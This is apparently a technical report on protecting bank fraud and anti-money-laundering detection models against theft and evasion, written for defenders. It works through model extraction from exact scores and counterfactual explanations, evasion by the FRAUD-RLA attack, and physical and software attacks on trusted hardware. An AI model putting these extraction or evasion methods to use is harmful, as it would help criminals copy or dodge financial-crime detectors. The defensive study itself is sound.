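RAND's list of controls for model weights recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for detecting unauthorised changes, but these offer different protection. A hash stored next to the model catches accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the model can usually replace the hash too.

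The signed package should include a version number, and servers should refuse any version older than the current one unless someone approves the change. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an older, properly signed model with known blind spots. The server should also check the signature before loading the model, because some common Python file formats can run code when loaded.

Thresholds change more often than weights because alert volumes vary and the number of investigators changes. A bank can keep the thresholds in a separate signed file that names the model version they belong to. Staff can then adjust a threshold without releasing a new model, and the signature still identifies who approved each change.

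RAND's third security level requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The same rule suits model releases, since a single dishonest approver could otherwise sign a weakened model. Signatures only show who approved the file, so the bank still has to test whether the model detects financial crime.

### File sizes and upload limits

Published studies of detection models seldom give file sizes, but the number and depth of the trees allow an estimate. One surrogate model in the bank-transfer experiment by Carminati and colleagues had 500 trees of up to 8 levels. Each tree has at most 511 splits and leaves, so at about 20 bytes each, the model would take up at most about 5 MB. Another had 200 trees of up to 14 levels, for a maximum of about 131 MB, though it would be much smaller in practice because many branches stop growing early. A bank can check the size of its own models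 in seconds, and 50 MB is a reasonable working figure for a large tree ensemble.

Some graph neural networks are an exception. If a network stores a learned list of 64 numbers for each of 5 million accounts, at 4 bytes per number, the lists alone take up 1.28 GB. The file also then holds information about individual customers, which is another reason to encrypt it.

For frontier models, RAND proposes limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In one example, authorised users can run their own code on a server that returns at most 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying a 1 TB model would take about 285 years, but a 50 MB detection model could be copied in just over five days. The suggested allowance of 1 GB per researcher per month would be enough for twenty copies of the smaller model.

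Scaling the limit down to match the model's size doesn't work either. At the fourth level, RAND suggests capping total annual output at around 5% of the weights' size, which is 2.5 MB for a 50 MB model. If each score takes 8 bytes, a bank with 100,000 payments a day would use up its annual allowance in just over three days. RAND acknowledges that such limits may stop being workable if small models become dangerous, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether the limits work for large ones.

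The limits on staff numbers need similar adjustment. The third level allows up to 20 people to make copies of the weights and up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. A bank's entire model team may be smaller than that, so adopting those limits might not remove anyone's access.

RAND's advice to give staff an interface to the weights instead of the file does apply to banks. An analyst can then submit test payments and receive scores without being able to download the model, and the bank can log the tests and limit their number.

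### Protecting the model in memory

Once a server has decrypted a model, the server's administrators can usually read the model from memory. In a cloud, whoever controls the hypervisor (the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer) can usually read it too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts a protected area of memory and uses the processor to keep other software out. Engineers call this approach confidential computing.

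*MammothDP* (2026), a design for training boosted decision trees on hardware that encrypts data in memory, distinguishes two kinds of this hardware. Intel's SGX protects a single application in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. The second kind is easier to adopt because a bank can run its existing scoring software on it. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that the user must trust the whole operating system and set up disk encryption separately.

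Intel's plans also simplify the choice for new systems. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that the company would drop SGX after its next generation of server chips, support existing machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX.

A TEE is useful for protecting a model because of attestation, in which the processor produces signed proof of what it is running. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software that loads. The machine generates a new key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The machine sends the report to the bank's key service, which checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, the measurement matches approved software, the firmware is current and debugging is off. The service encrypts the model's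 data key with the machine's public key and sends it only if every check passes. An administrator who copied the encrypted model to an ordinary server would not receive the key.

RAND includes confidential computing at its fourth level and adds that the protected software should output only the model's response, never the weights or the key. This restriction matters because attestation proves which code loaded but not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system. If the approved scoring program has a bug that lets a user download the model, it will still pass attestation.

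Attestation may also fail to show where the machine is or who runs it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that reports from protected virtual machines do not identify the cloud provider, whom users implicitly trust. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A bank can reduce the risk if its key service also checks the machine's identity against a list of processors the bank owns or rents.

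The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Chrapek and colleagues found that processor TEEs reduced language models' throughput by less than 10% and increased latency, the wait for each result, by less than 20%. TDX's overhead was higher, at 12% to 24%, when they spread the work over two processors. Much of a bank's workload is more like computing features from large tables of payments. *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) found that standard table queries took about 1.5 times as long in an enclave, and loading the tables took 2.3 to 4.1 times as long. In *Sharing without Showing* (2024), small analytics services, one of which ran a simple classifier, took about 1.6 times as long on average.

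Suppose a bank takes 20 milliseconds to compute a payment's features and 2 milliseconds to score it. If the first step takes 1.5 times as long and the second 1.6 times as long, the total rises from 22 to about 33 milliseconds, which most payment systems could accept. None of these experiments timed a live fraud detector, so a bank should time its own.

Tree ensembles rarely need graphics processors, but a bank might use them for a large graph network. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% for language models on well-configured systems and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found that the loss varied by model and advised against planning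 around one fixed figure.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that used a small device placed between a server's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the deterministic memory encryption in current TEEs. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn from the repetition. Fixing this requires changes to the processor.

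Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement said that physical attacks of this kind were outside the scope of its protections, and SecurityWeek reported the same position from AMD. SC Media reported that neither company planned mitigations. The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

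Much of this dispute is about whom the customer has to trust. The primer on AMD's system points out that the company running a cloud server's hypervisor usually owns the building too. A customer using SEV-SNP has to trust that company as owner of the building but not as operator of the hypervisor. SEV-SNP still has some value for a bank worried about a bribed technician, because far more people can log in to a server remotely than can open it up. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better.

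In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that makes a server keep old data in memory when it should write new data. On Intel TDX, they used it to read a protected machine's memory and to forge attestation, so that a malicious machine could appear to be running approved software. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server once. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system through its memory connection, whereas earlier attacks could only read data.

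Two further attacks on AMD processors require no physical access. *Mior* (2026), from the confidential-computing research project XCA, presents a software-only attack that can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the attacker must control the server's hypervisor and startup firmware and have a device such as a graphics card installed. The second attack, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, and a model's data key would be a similar target.

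AMD issued firmware and microcode, low-level software for its processors, dated August 2026. It planned to send server makers the remaining updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Intel's TDX also needs regular patching. Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity TDX flaws in August. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported critical flaws in TDX software in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. They were among more than 200 Intel and AMD vulnerabilities, some of which still had no fix.

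Trusted hardware is therefore useful as an extra barrier against a server's operators, but it does not justify relaxing other controls. A bank that uses it should withhold keys from machines with outdated firmware. It should also give each model version its own key, so that an attacker who breaks into one machine gets only the models loaded there.

### Computing on encrypted data

Some cryptographic methods can compute a score without decrypting everything first. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. Multiparty computation lets two or more parties compute the result together without showing each other their inputs.

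Many of these systems hide the customer's data from the model's operator but do not hide the model from the machine that runs it. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) states that its server holds the weights in readable form and that only ordinary operational controls keep them secret. A bank that wants to hide weights from a cloud provider needs a system that encrypts the model as well, so it should check what a product protects before considering its speed.

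These methods are slow. Chrapek and colleagues say homomorphic encryption can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) tested a relatively simple kind of classifier and found that encryption made it about 1,000 times slower. The large genomic model took 1.86 hours to process one encrypted example.

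Simple models can still be fast enough for some purposes. In *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026), multiparty computation took about 0.079 seconds for each linear regression result, roughly 600 times as long as normal. Scoring 100,000 payments one after another would take about 2.2 hours. This would be too slow for checking card payments at busy times before they go through, but could be fast enough for an overnight AML run.

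For tree ensembles, research has mostly tried to improve on the speed of other encrypted methods. *SilentWood* (2024) ran XGBoost models on encrypted data 25.8 times as fast as a tool from the encryption company Zama and 2.2 times as fast as a multiparty method. *Kangaroo* (2025), which also hides the structure of the trees, was 3 to 44 times as fast as earlier systems for large decision trees. A bank can't tell from these ratios whether either system would meet the bank's deadline for a payment.

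The available tools have practical limits besides speed. When SilentWood tested Zama's tool, it accepted values of at most 14 bits, or 16,384 distinct levels. A bank would have had to round its features to fit, which could blur the difference between a payment just under a limit and one just over it. *Pragmatic Comparison* left random forests out of its multiparty tests because the library it used had no ready-made version.

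Chrapek and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption impractical outside a few structured cases, while Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, argues that encrypted computation is resource-intensive but scalable. She also warns that someone who can measure a chip's physical behaviour might extract weights even while the chip works on encrypted data. The overhead is hard to justify for a bank that can run a 50 MB model on its own server. Homomorphic encryption is better suited to joint projects in which several banks want to score payments without revealing their customers to each other.

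### Which protection suits which setting

| Setting | Main worry | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own data centre | Its own administrators, and intruders using their accounts | Envelope encryption, signatures and few administrators. A TEE is optional |
| Public cloud | The provider's staff, and stolen cloud credentials | The same, with the bank controlling its keys. A TEE is worth its cost for a strong detector |
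| Vendor's model on bank premises | The vendor fears that the bank or its staff will copy the model | A TEE with the vendor's key service, plus a contract |
| Code on customers' phones | The customer, or criminals who install the app | Keep the model on the bank's server |

When a vendor installs a model at a bank, the bank has unlimited physical access to the machine. Current trusted execution environments (TEEs) are weakest against that kind of access, so the vendor relies partly on its contract to protect the model. The bank also takes on a risk, because its monitoring can't restart if the vendor's key service is down or the vendor goes out of business. The bank should insist on a recovery key held by a third party and on permission to attack the model in its own tests.

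A phone app can't keep weights secret for long, because the attacker owns the device. Encryption only delays someone who can watch the app decrypt the model. The app should collect signals, such as whether malware seems to be controlling the screen, and send them to a server for scoring. If a bank must run a model on the phone, perhaps to work offline, it should assume that criminals have a copy and keep a second model on its server.

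### Choosing keys after the advances of 2026

RSA, a widely used type of public-key encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number. In September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose from 829 bits to 862 and then 896, both times with the help of AI coding agents. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that have large numbers of graphics processors.

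These results don't weaken the encryption of the model file, because AES doesn't depend on factoring. The same is true of the key-encrypting key if it is also an AES key, which it can be when one HSM both encrypts and decrypts the data keys. RSA is more likely to appear where the system connects to other systems.

| Use | Common choice | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | AES-256 | Keep it |
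| Encrypting data keys in the HSM | AES-256, sometimes RSA | Use AES-256 |
| Connections and vendor deliveries | RSA or elliptic curves | Remove 1,024-bit RSA and add ML-KEM, a post-quantum method |
| Signing models | RSA or elliptic curves | Use at least 3,072 bits for RSA and plan a move to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature |
| Attestation | Chosen by the chip maker | Ask for its replacement schedule |

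The usual 2,048-bit RSA keys are not in immediate danger from these methods. Standard estimates put a 1,024-bit key at about 80 bits of strength and a 2,048-bit key at about 112, so breaking the longer one takes about 4 billion times as much work. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at either length, as well as elliptic-curve cryptography, so standards bodies have introduced post-quantum methods. AMD's attestation reports currently use elliptic-curve signatures, and Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX.

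AI may also find weaknesses that no one has planned for. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to recent cryptographic findings by their models. A bank can still make its algorithms easy to replace by recording which algorithm protects each model and by using old and new methods together during a transition, so that an attacker has to break both.

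Signatures are more urgent than encryption. If someone copies an encrypted model today and breaks the encryption in ten years, the bank will probably have replaced the model many times, although any customer information in it might still be sensitive. Someone who breaks the signing key while it is in use could create a model that the bank's servers accept immediately.

### How the protection fails

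| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A readable copy remains on a test server | A search by hash, file type or size finds it |
| An intruder steals a scoring server's identity | The key log contains extra requests or an unfamiliar machine |
| The key service goes down | Restarted servers produce no scores |
| Staff turn off signature checks during an emergency and forget to restore them | A deliberately unsigned test model loads without an error |
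| Someone reinstalls an old model | Scoring records contain an old version number |
| An update disables memory encryption | Checks of the machine's settings no longer match the approved list |
| An attacker breaks the trusted hardware | Possibly nothing |
| An insider copies the model during normal work | Often nothing, unless a colleague notices |

Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that a firmware update had silently disabled memory encryption on AMD's consumer processors. A bank would not normally use these chips in a server, but the case shows why it should check that its protections are still active after each update.

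A successful attack on a TEE may leave no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, and the machine's attestation status did not change. Banks therefore have to rely on prompt patching, guarded server rooms and maintenance records that show who opened a machine.

Encryption gives the least protection against an insider who needs the model to do their job. The key service will approve their request, and the log entry will look ordinary. The bank can have fewer such insiders by letting most staff query the model without downloading it. It can also place a decoy model on a server that no one has reason to use and raise an alarm if someone opens it, though RAND notes that many experts doubt decoys work. Colleagues may be a better source of warning. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where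 employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Some secrets are small enough for a person to take without copying a file. A model developer could memorise the three numbers in the earlier logistic regression example, and an investigator can remember a threshold. When someone with that knowledge leaves on bad terms, the bank should change the thresholds and test its detector as if a criminal knew how it worked.

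## Limiting what a model's decisions reveal

Encryption protects the model file, but outsiders can still see some of the actions a bank takes based on the model's scores. An attacker who observes enough of these actions can train a copy of the model or learn which payments pass. If the attacker can see exact scores, a handful of queries can be enough to copy a simple model. Decisions to accept or decline a payment reveal much less, and AML alerts reveal very little unless someone inside the bank discloses them. The easiest protection is therefore to keep scores inside the bank.

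### Recovering a model from exact scores

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, cloud services that returned a probability with each prediction. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, on public data.

Logistic regression is the simplest case. It converts a weighted sum z into a probability p, and an attacker who sees p can recover z by calculating ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the model's weights. A model with three features has four unknowns, the three coefficients and the constant, so four queries are enough to find them.

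| Features present | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.247262% | −6 | The constant is −6 |
| New recipient | 1.098694% | −4.5 | Its coefficient is 1.5 |
| Unusually large amount | 1.798621% | −4 | Its coefficient is 2 |
| Foreign recipient | 0.669285% | −5 | Its coefficient is 1 |

An attacker needs d + 1 queries to extract a model with d features, regardless of how much data the bank used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to extract their two-class logistic regressions. Extracting a larger model from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about seven cents.

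Attacking a decision tree requires a different method because its scores jump from one leaf to the next. If each leaf has its own score, the score identifies the leaf, and the attacker can vary one feature at a time to find the splits. The attack took 1,150 queries on a tree with 26 leaves and 29,609 on one with 318 leaves, both times using some queries that left features blank. The researchers did not attack random forests or other ensembles, which they suspected would be harder to copy. Their results show what exact scores can reveal, but a bank can't use them to estimate how many queries it would take to copy its own gradient-boosting model.

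Rounding the scores gives limited protection. In tests on regression models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places did not weaken the attack. Rounding to two or three places did, but the attack still worked far better than one that used only the model's decisions. If the bank in the example rounded its probabilities to three places, the attacker would calculate coefficients of 1.71, 2.21 and 1.26 instead of 1.5, 2 and 1. They would still know which feature mattered most, and could improve the estimates by testing payments with higher scores.

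A company can also reveal scores by accident. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes how researchers imitated Proofpoint's email filter in 2019, the case mentioned earlier. The filter left its scores in email headers. The researchers sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict them. They then used this copy to find words that improved an email's score. A bank could make the same mistake by leaving a fraud score in a message to a merchant or in the data sent to its phone app.

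### Learning from accept or decline

A score with five decimal places can take about 100,000 values and carry up to 17 bits of information, while a decision to accept or decline carries at most one. Using only the predicted class, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to build a copy of a two-class logistic regression that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. A near-exact copy took about 2,050, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave about 99% agreement on test data.

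Copying a bank's model is harder than even these figures suggest. In most of the tests the attacker could set every feature directly, whereas a fraudster submits a payment and the bank computes the features from it. The queries also cost a fraudster more. If a fraudster made 827 payments and the bank declined half of them and blocked the cards, about 410 cards would be lost.

Cryptographers have recently made progress on copying neural networks from their decisions alone. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gave the first complete demonstration on trained deep networks without seeing their internals. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks classified small images and had only 16 units in each hidden layer. The attack also assumes the attacker knows the number of layers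 and units and can submit any input. A card fraudster can't submit any input, because payments come in whole cents and nobody can freely choose a card's average spending over the past quarter.

Depth may also protect some networks. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single unit that is almost always active can block this kind of attack until the attacker recovers its weights. The obvious way is to find an input that switches the unit off, but this gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper also proposes a partial workaround. Both papers study neural networks, so they offer little evidence about the tree ensembles that most banks use.

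An attacker who sees only a model's decisions can still learn to evade it if they can query it freely and know which features it uses. In a 2021 exercise described by MITRE, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own anti-malware models. The product computed its features on the user's machine, so the team could reverse engineer them. They labelled a collection of files with the product's verdicts, trained a substitute model on those labels and used it to alter malware. Most of the altered files got past the real detector. A bank can make its features harder to discover by computing them on its own servers, and make repeated queries harder by blocking cards after declined payments.

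### FRAUD-RLA, an attack that sees only whether a payment passed

A fraudster may not need a copy of the model. FRAUD-RLA, the simulated card-fraud attack published in 2025, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn a reward. It chooses the parts of a payment that a fraudster controls, such as the amount, and earns a reward if the payment goes through. Lunghi and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither the trained weights nor the card's payment history.

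The researchers tested FRAUD-RLA on three kinds of data: simulated card payments, about 250,000 real European card payments from 2013 with disguised features, and artificial clusters of points at three levels of difficulty. They attacked two detection systems, one built on a random forest and one on a neural network, each with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry attacks, which draw payments from a statistical model of genuine ones. The mimicry attacker had a sample of genuine payments, whereas FRAUD-RLA started with no data.

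The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that passed.

| Data, and what the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated payments, all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated payments, no control or knowledge of card and terminal histories | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
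| Simulated payments, no control or knowledge of card and terminal histories | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real payments, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The third and fourth rows are closest to ordinary card fraud, where the thief knows little about the card's history. Against the random forest, FRAUD-RLA hardly improved in 4,000 attempts and ended up doing about as well as mimicry. Against the neural network, it got 97% of payments through. Before the attack, the two models had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

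Lunghi and colleagues write that FRAUD-RLA consistently beat the mimicry attacks, but the random forest results are mixed. When the attacker controlled all the features in the artificial data of medium difficulty, mimicry succeeded every time, and FRAUD-RLA's success rate was 47 percentage points lower.

The attack also uses up a lot of cards. When the attacker had full control of the simulated payments, 85% of the first 300 attempts against the random forest failed. If the bank blocked a card after each failure, the fraudster would lose 255 cards. Criminals can buy stolen card details in bulk, so this would not stop a large operation, but it would give the bank many chances to notice the attack.

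The success rates would probably differ at a real bank. The researchers balanced fraudulent and genuine payments in their data, but a bank sees very few frauds and sets its threshold by how many alerts its staff can handle. They also left out limits on how often a card can pay, delays caused by human review, and categories such as merchant type. They say the attack is not ready for use against a real system. Still, FRAUD-RLA defeated the neural network without access to its weights, so encrypting them would not have stopped the attack.

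### Why launderers get less feedback

Card fraudsters learn within seconds that a payment was declined, but an AML alert is confidential and usually doesn't stop the payment. If FRAUD-RLA attacked an AML model and counted every completed payment as a success, it would record a success almost every time, even when the payment triggered an alert.

Waiting for a more reliable signal would take too long. If a bank runs its AML monitoring once a month, 300 attempts made one after another would take 25 years. Using 300 accounts at once would be faster, but each would need a holder who could pass the bank's identity checks, and similar behaviour across the accounts could raise an alert. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work, so their experiment does not measure how much a launderer could learn from it.

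Launderers do get some signals, though most have several possible causes.

| What the customer notices | Usual delay | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The bank holds a payment | Hours or days | A fraud check, a name similar to one on a sanctions list or a technical fault |
| The bank asks for documents | Days to months | A routine review of the customer's details |
| The bank closes the account | Often months | A commercial decision, or any of the account's past payments |

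A bank can make these signals less informative by treating routine and suspicious cases alike. If it sends 1,000 document requests a month, 50 prompted by alerts and 950 by routine reviews, a customer who receives one has, on average, a 5% chance of having triggered an alert. A launderer has more reason than most to suspect an alert, but the request won't confirm it if the wording and timing are the same in both cases. Closing accounts at a fixed interval after an alert would reveal more, because a group with many accounts could work back from the closure dates to the payments responsible.

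A bribed investigator could give a launderer much faster feedback by looking up whether an account had an open case. The bank should log these searches and question staff who look up cases they are not working on.

### What a bank can control, and at what cost

According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), an attacker who wants to copy a model needs access to a system that runs it, valid inputs, enough queries, visible outputs and a computer to train the copy on. A bank can limit all of these except the computer.

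| Control | How it limits the attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep scores inside the bank | They see only decisions | Merchants and partner firms can't choose their own cut-offs |
| Give coarse reason codes | They can't tell which feature or rule mattered | More customers phone to ask |
| Limit the rate of attempts | They get fewer queries | Some genuine customers can't retry a payment |
| Review some low scores at random | A low score no longer guarantees that nobody will look | Investigators have less time for high scores |
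| Watch for probing | The bank can block them before they learn much | Analysts must check false alarms |
| Close vendor sandboxes | They lose a safe place to practise | Testing new connections takes longer |

Keeping scores inside the bank gives the most protection for the least money. If a merchant needs to know how risky a payment is, the bank can send one of three bands, such as low, medium and high, instead of a number. Some payment processors show merchants a numerical risk score, which a criminal could see by registering as a merchant. The tool recommended in the previous section, which lets analysts query a model without downloading it, has the same problem. An analyst who receives exact scores could copy a simple model in a few dozen queries, so the tool should return rounded scores by default and record requests for exact ones.

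Reason codes should also be few and broad. A list of eight possible reasons adds at most three bits of information to each decline. "We could not approve this payment" reveals less than "over your daily limit for new recipients", which discloses a feature and the fact that it has a threshold.

A limit on attempts per card does little against someone who uses each card once. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper about AI services in general, treats querying from many accounts as the modern form of the threat. A bank should also count attempts by device, merchant, recipient and network address. These wider limits catch more innocent people, such as students who share a university's network, so an extra identity check is often better than a refusal.

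Those counts can also reveal probing. If a merchant normally has 10 declined payments a day, the 255 failures in the example above would be obvious if they all happened there in one day. They would be much harder to see if they were spread across many merchants and several weeks, and a card network that sees payments from many banks would be better placed to find them. Other signs of probing include series of payments that differ in only one respect and amounts that close in on a particular value. *SoK* (2026), a review of how explanations leak information about models, warns that monitoring query volume becomes less useful as attacks need fewer queries.

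Random review catches very little crime directly. The invented bank from the first section misses 40 illicit payments a day among the 99,500 it does not flag. If investigators spent 25 of their 500 daily reviews on a random sample of those, they would find an illicit payment about once every 100 days. If they instead sampled from the 2,000 payments just below the threshold, and half of the missed payments were there, they would find one about every four days. Either way, they would skip the 25 lowest-scoring alerts and could miss up to three illicit payments a day at the bank's average precision, though probably fewer at the bottom of the list. The bank should therefore keep the sample small and use it mainly to learn what the model misses.

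A vendor's sandbox is a test system that lets prospective clients submit invented payments and see the results. If it runs the live model and returns scores, a criminal can query the model cheaply and get precise outputs without putting any cards at risk, as Tramèr and colleagues could. The bank's contract should require the vendor to run a different model in the sandbox, trained on synthetic data, and to close test accounts when a project ends. Engineers can still use the sandbox to check message formats, but they need a controlled test of the real model before launch.

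Attackers may respond to these controls by turning to other sources of information. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a progression from queries to other sources of data, and then to physical traces such as a processor's behaviour. For a bank, the most likely alternative source is a set of customer payments, which could support a surrogate or mimicry attack even if the attacker never saw a score.

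### Explaining decisions to customers

Customers reasonably want to know why a bank blocked their payment or closed their account. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. An automated account closure might be significant enough, though a short hold that the customer can clear by phone may not be.

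In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in terms the person could understand, but it did not have to hand over the algorithm. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's interests against the company's.

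A counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would change a result, can reveal a great deal about a model. Suppose a bank declines payments when 3a + 4b exceeds 50, where a is the amount a customer has sent to new recipients this week and b is the amount sent abroad, both in thousands of euros. A customer with 10 of each has a total of 70. The bank tells them that the smallest change that would have let the payment through was €2,400 less to new recipients and €3,200 less abroad. Those reductions are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the coefficients. The new amounts, 7.6 and 6.8, lie on the boundary, so the customer can also calculate the limit of 50 and has the whole rule from one explanation.

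The example works because the bank reported the nearest point in ordinary straight-line distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual is enough to copy any linear model if the distance measure is differentiable, as this one is. With some other measures, the number of counterfactuals needed grows in proportion to the number of features. A bank that gives counterfactuals can therefore make its model harder to copy by changing how it measures distance, but the gain is small if the model has only a few features.

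More complex models are also vulnerable. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents methods that use counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosting models exactly. *SoK* cites an experiment on census income data in which 1,000 counterfactual queries produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time, even though the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Giving several different counterfactuals for one decision, which may help a customer, made copying easier.

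A bank can reduce the conflict by explaining the case without giving exact limits. It could tell the customer that the payment was unusually large for the account and was going to a new recipient, and that confirming it through the app would release it. An honest customer will often find this more useful than the exact limit. If someone makes a formal request, a trained employee can describe the kinds of data used and how they affected the decision, and the bank can reserve the exact figures for a regulator or court. This answer may be less complete than the customer wants, so the bank should also offer a human review.

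The risk of explaining a model's decision depends on who asks. A thief with a stolen card gains little from formally requesting an explanation, because the bank checks the person's identity and replies to the real cardholder. Someone who moves criminal money through their own account can make a legitimate request, and a group can compare the answers. The bank should therefore record the explanations it gives and look for clusters of requests from connected accounts.

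In AML cases, the ban on tipping off limits what the bank can say, and EU law lets member states restrict customers' access to their data where disclosure would obstruct anti-money-laundering work. The bank still needs a standard reply that staff can give truthfully whether or not a report exists. If it refused to explain decisions only to customers under suspicion, the refusal would tip them off.

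## Designing an adversarial test of a money-laundering model

An adversarial test measures how much laundering a bank still catches after simulated launderers change their behaviour to avoid detection. The hard part is deciding what those launderers can do, because a test that allows impossible payments will find weaknesses no criminal could use. The bank also needs to try random changes, because some models get worse after almost any change, so a clever attack that succeeds against them proves little. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the result. In the worked example below, it barely changes while the share of illicit payments caught falls from 70% to 42%.

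### How this differs from ordinary validation

Banks already check their models in two main ways. In back-testing, they run the model on a past period it did not train on and count how many known cases it finds. In threshold tuning, they check whether the score that triggers an alert is set at the right level. Investigators might review 200 cases that scored just above the threshold and 200 that scored just below it. If 6 of those above and 5 of those below deserve a report, the bank is ignoring cases almost as suspicious as the ones it reviews, so it has reason to lower the threshold. If the counts are 1 and 0, it can probably raise the threshold. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) mentions a more automated version that combines clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups, with mathematical optimisation.

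Sampling just below the alert line and back-testing both measure the model against past behaviour. Suppose the alert line is at 0.25, and a launderer whose payments used to score 0.30 now makes payments that score 0.02. Reviewers who sample only payments scoring just below 0.25 would miss the new ones, and a back-test would still count the old ones as caught.

Testing a model on changed behaviour comes closer to an adversarial test. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source payment simulator built by the research centre AI Sweden with two Swedish banks. In one experiment, simulated launderers used three payment patterns for eight weeks and then switched to others. Models trained on the first eight weeks did worse the later they were tested, apart from a temporary recovery because the new patterns began in much the same way as the old ones. But these launderers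 switched on a fixed schedule, whatever the model caught, whereas in an adversarial test they would look for changes that defeat the particular model being tested.

The older checks should come first. A model that misses most known cases in a back-test needs improving before anyone spends weeks attacking it.

### Nine decisions to make in advance

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues give an unusually complete example of a test plan in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026). They attacked a graph neural network that scores payments in AMLworld, the synthetic IBM data described in the first section.

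| Decision | Question for the bank | Choice by Heijmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Are we testing rules, one model or the whole pipeline? | One model |
| 2. Attacker's knowledge | What has the attacker seen? | The model, all the payments and the correct labels |
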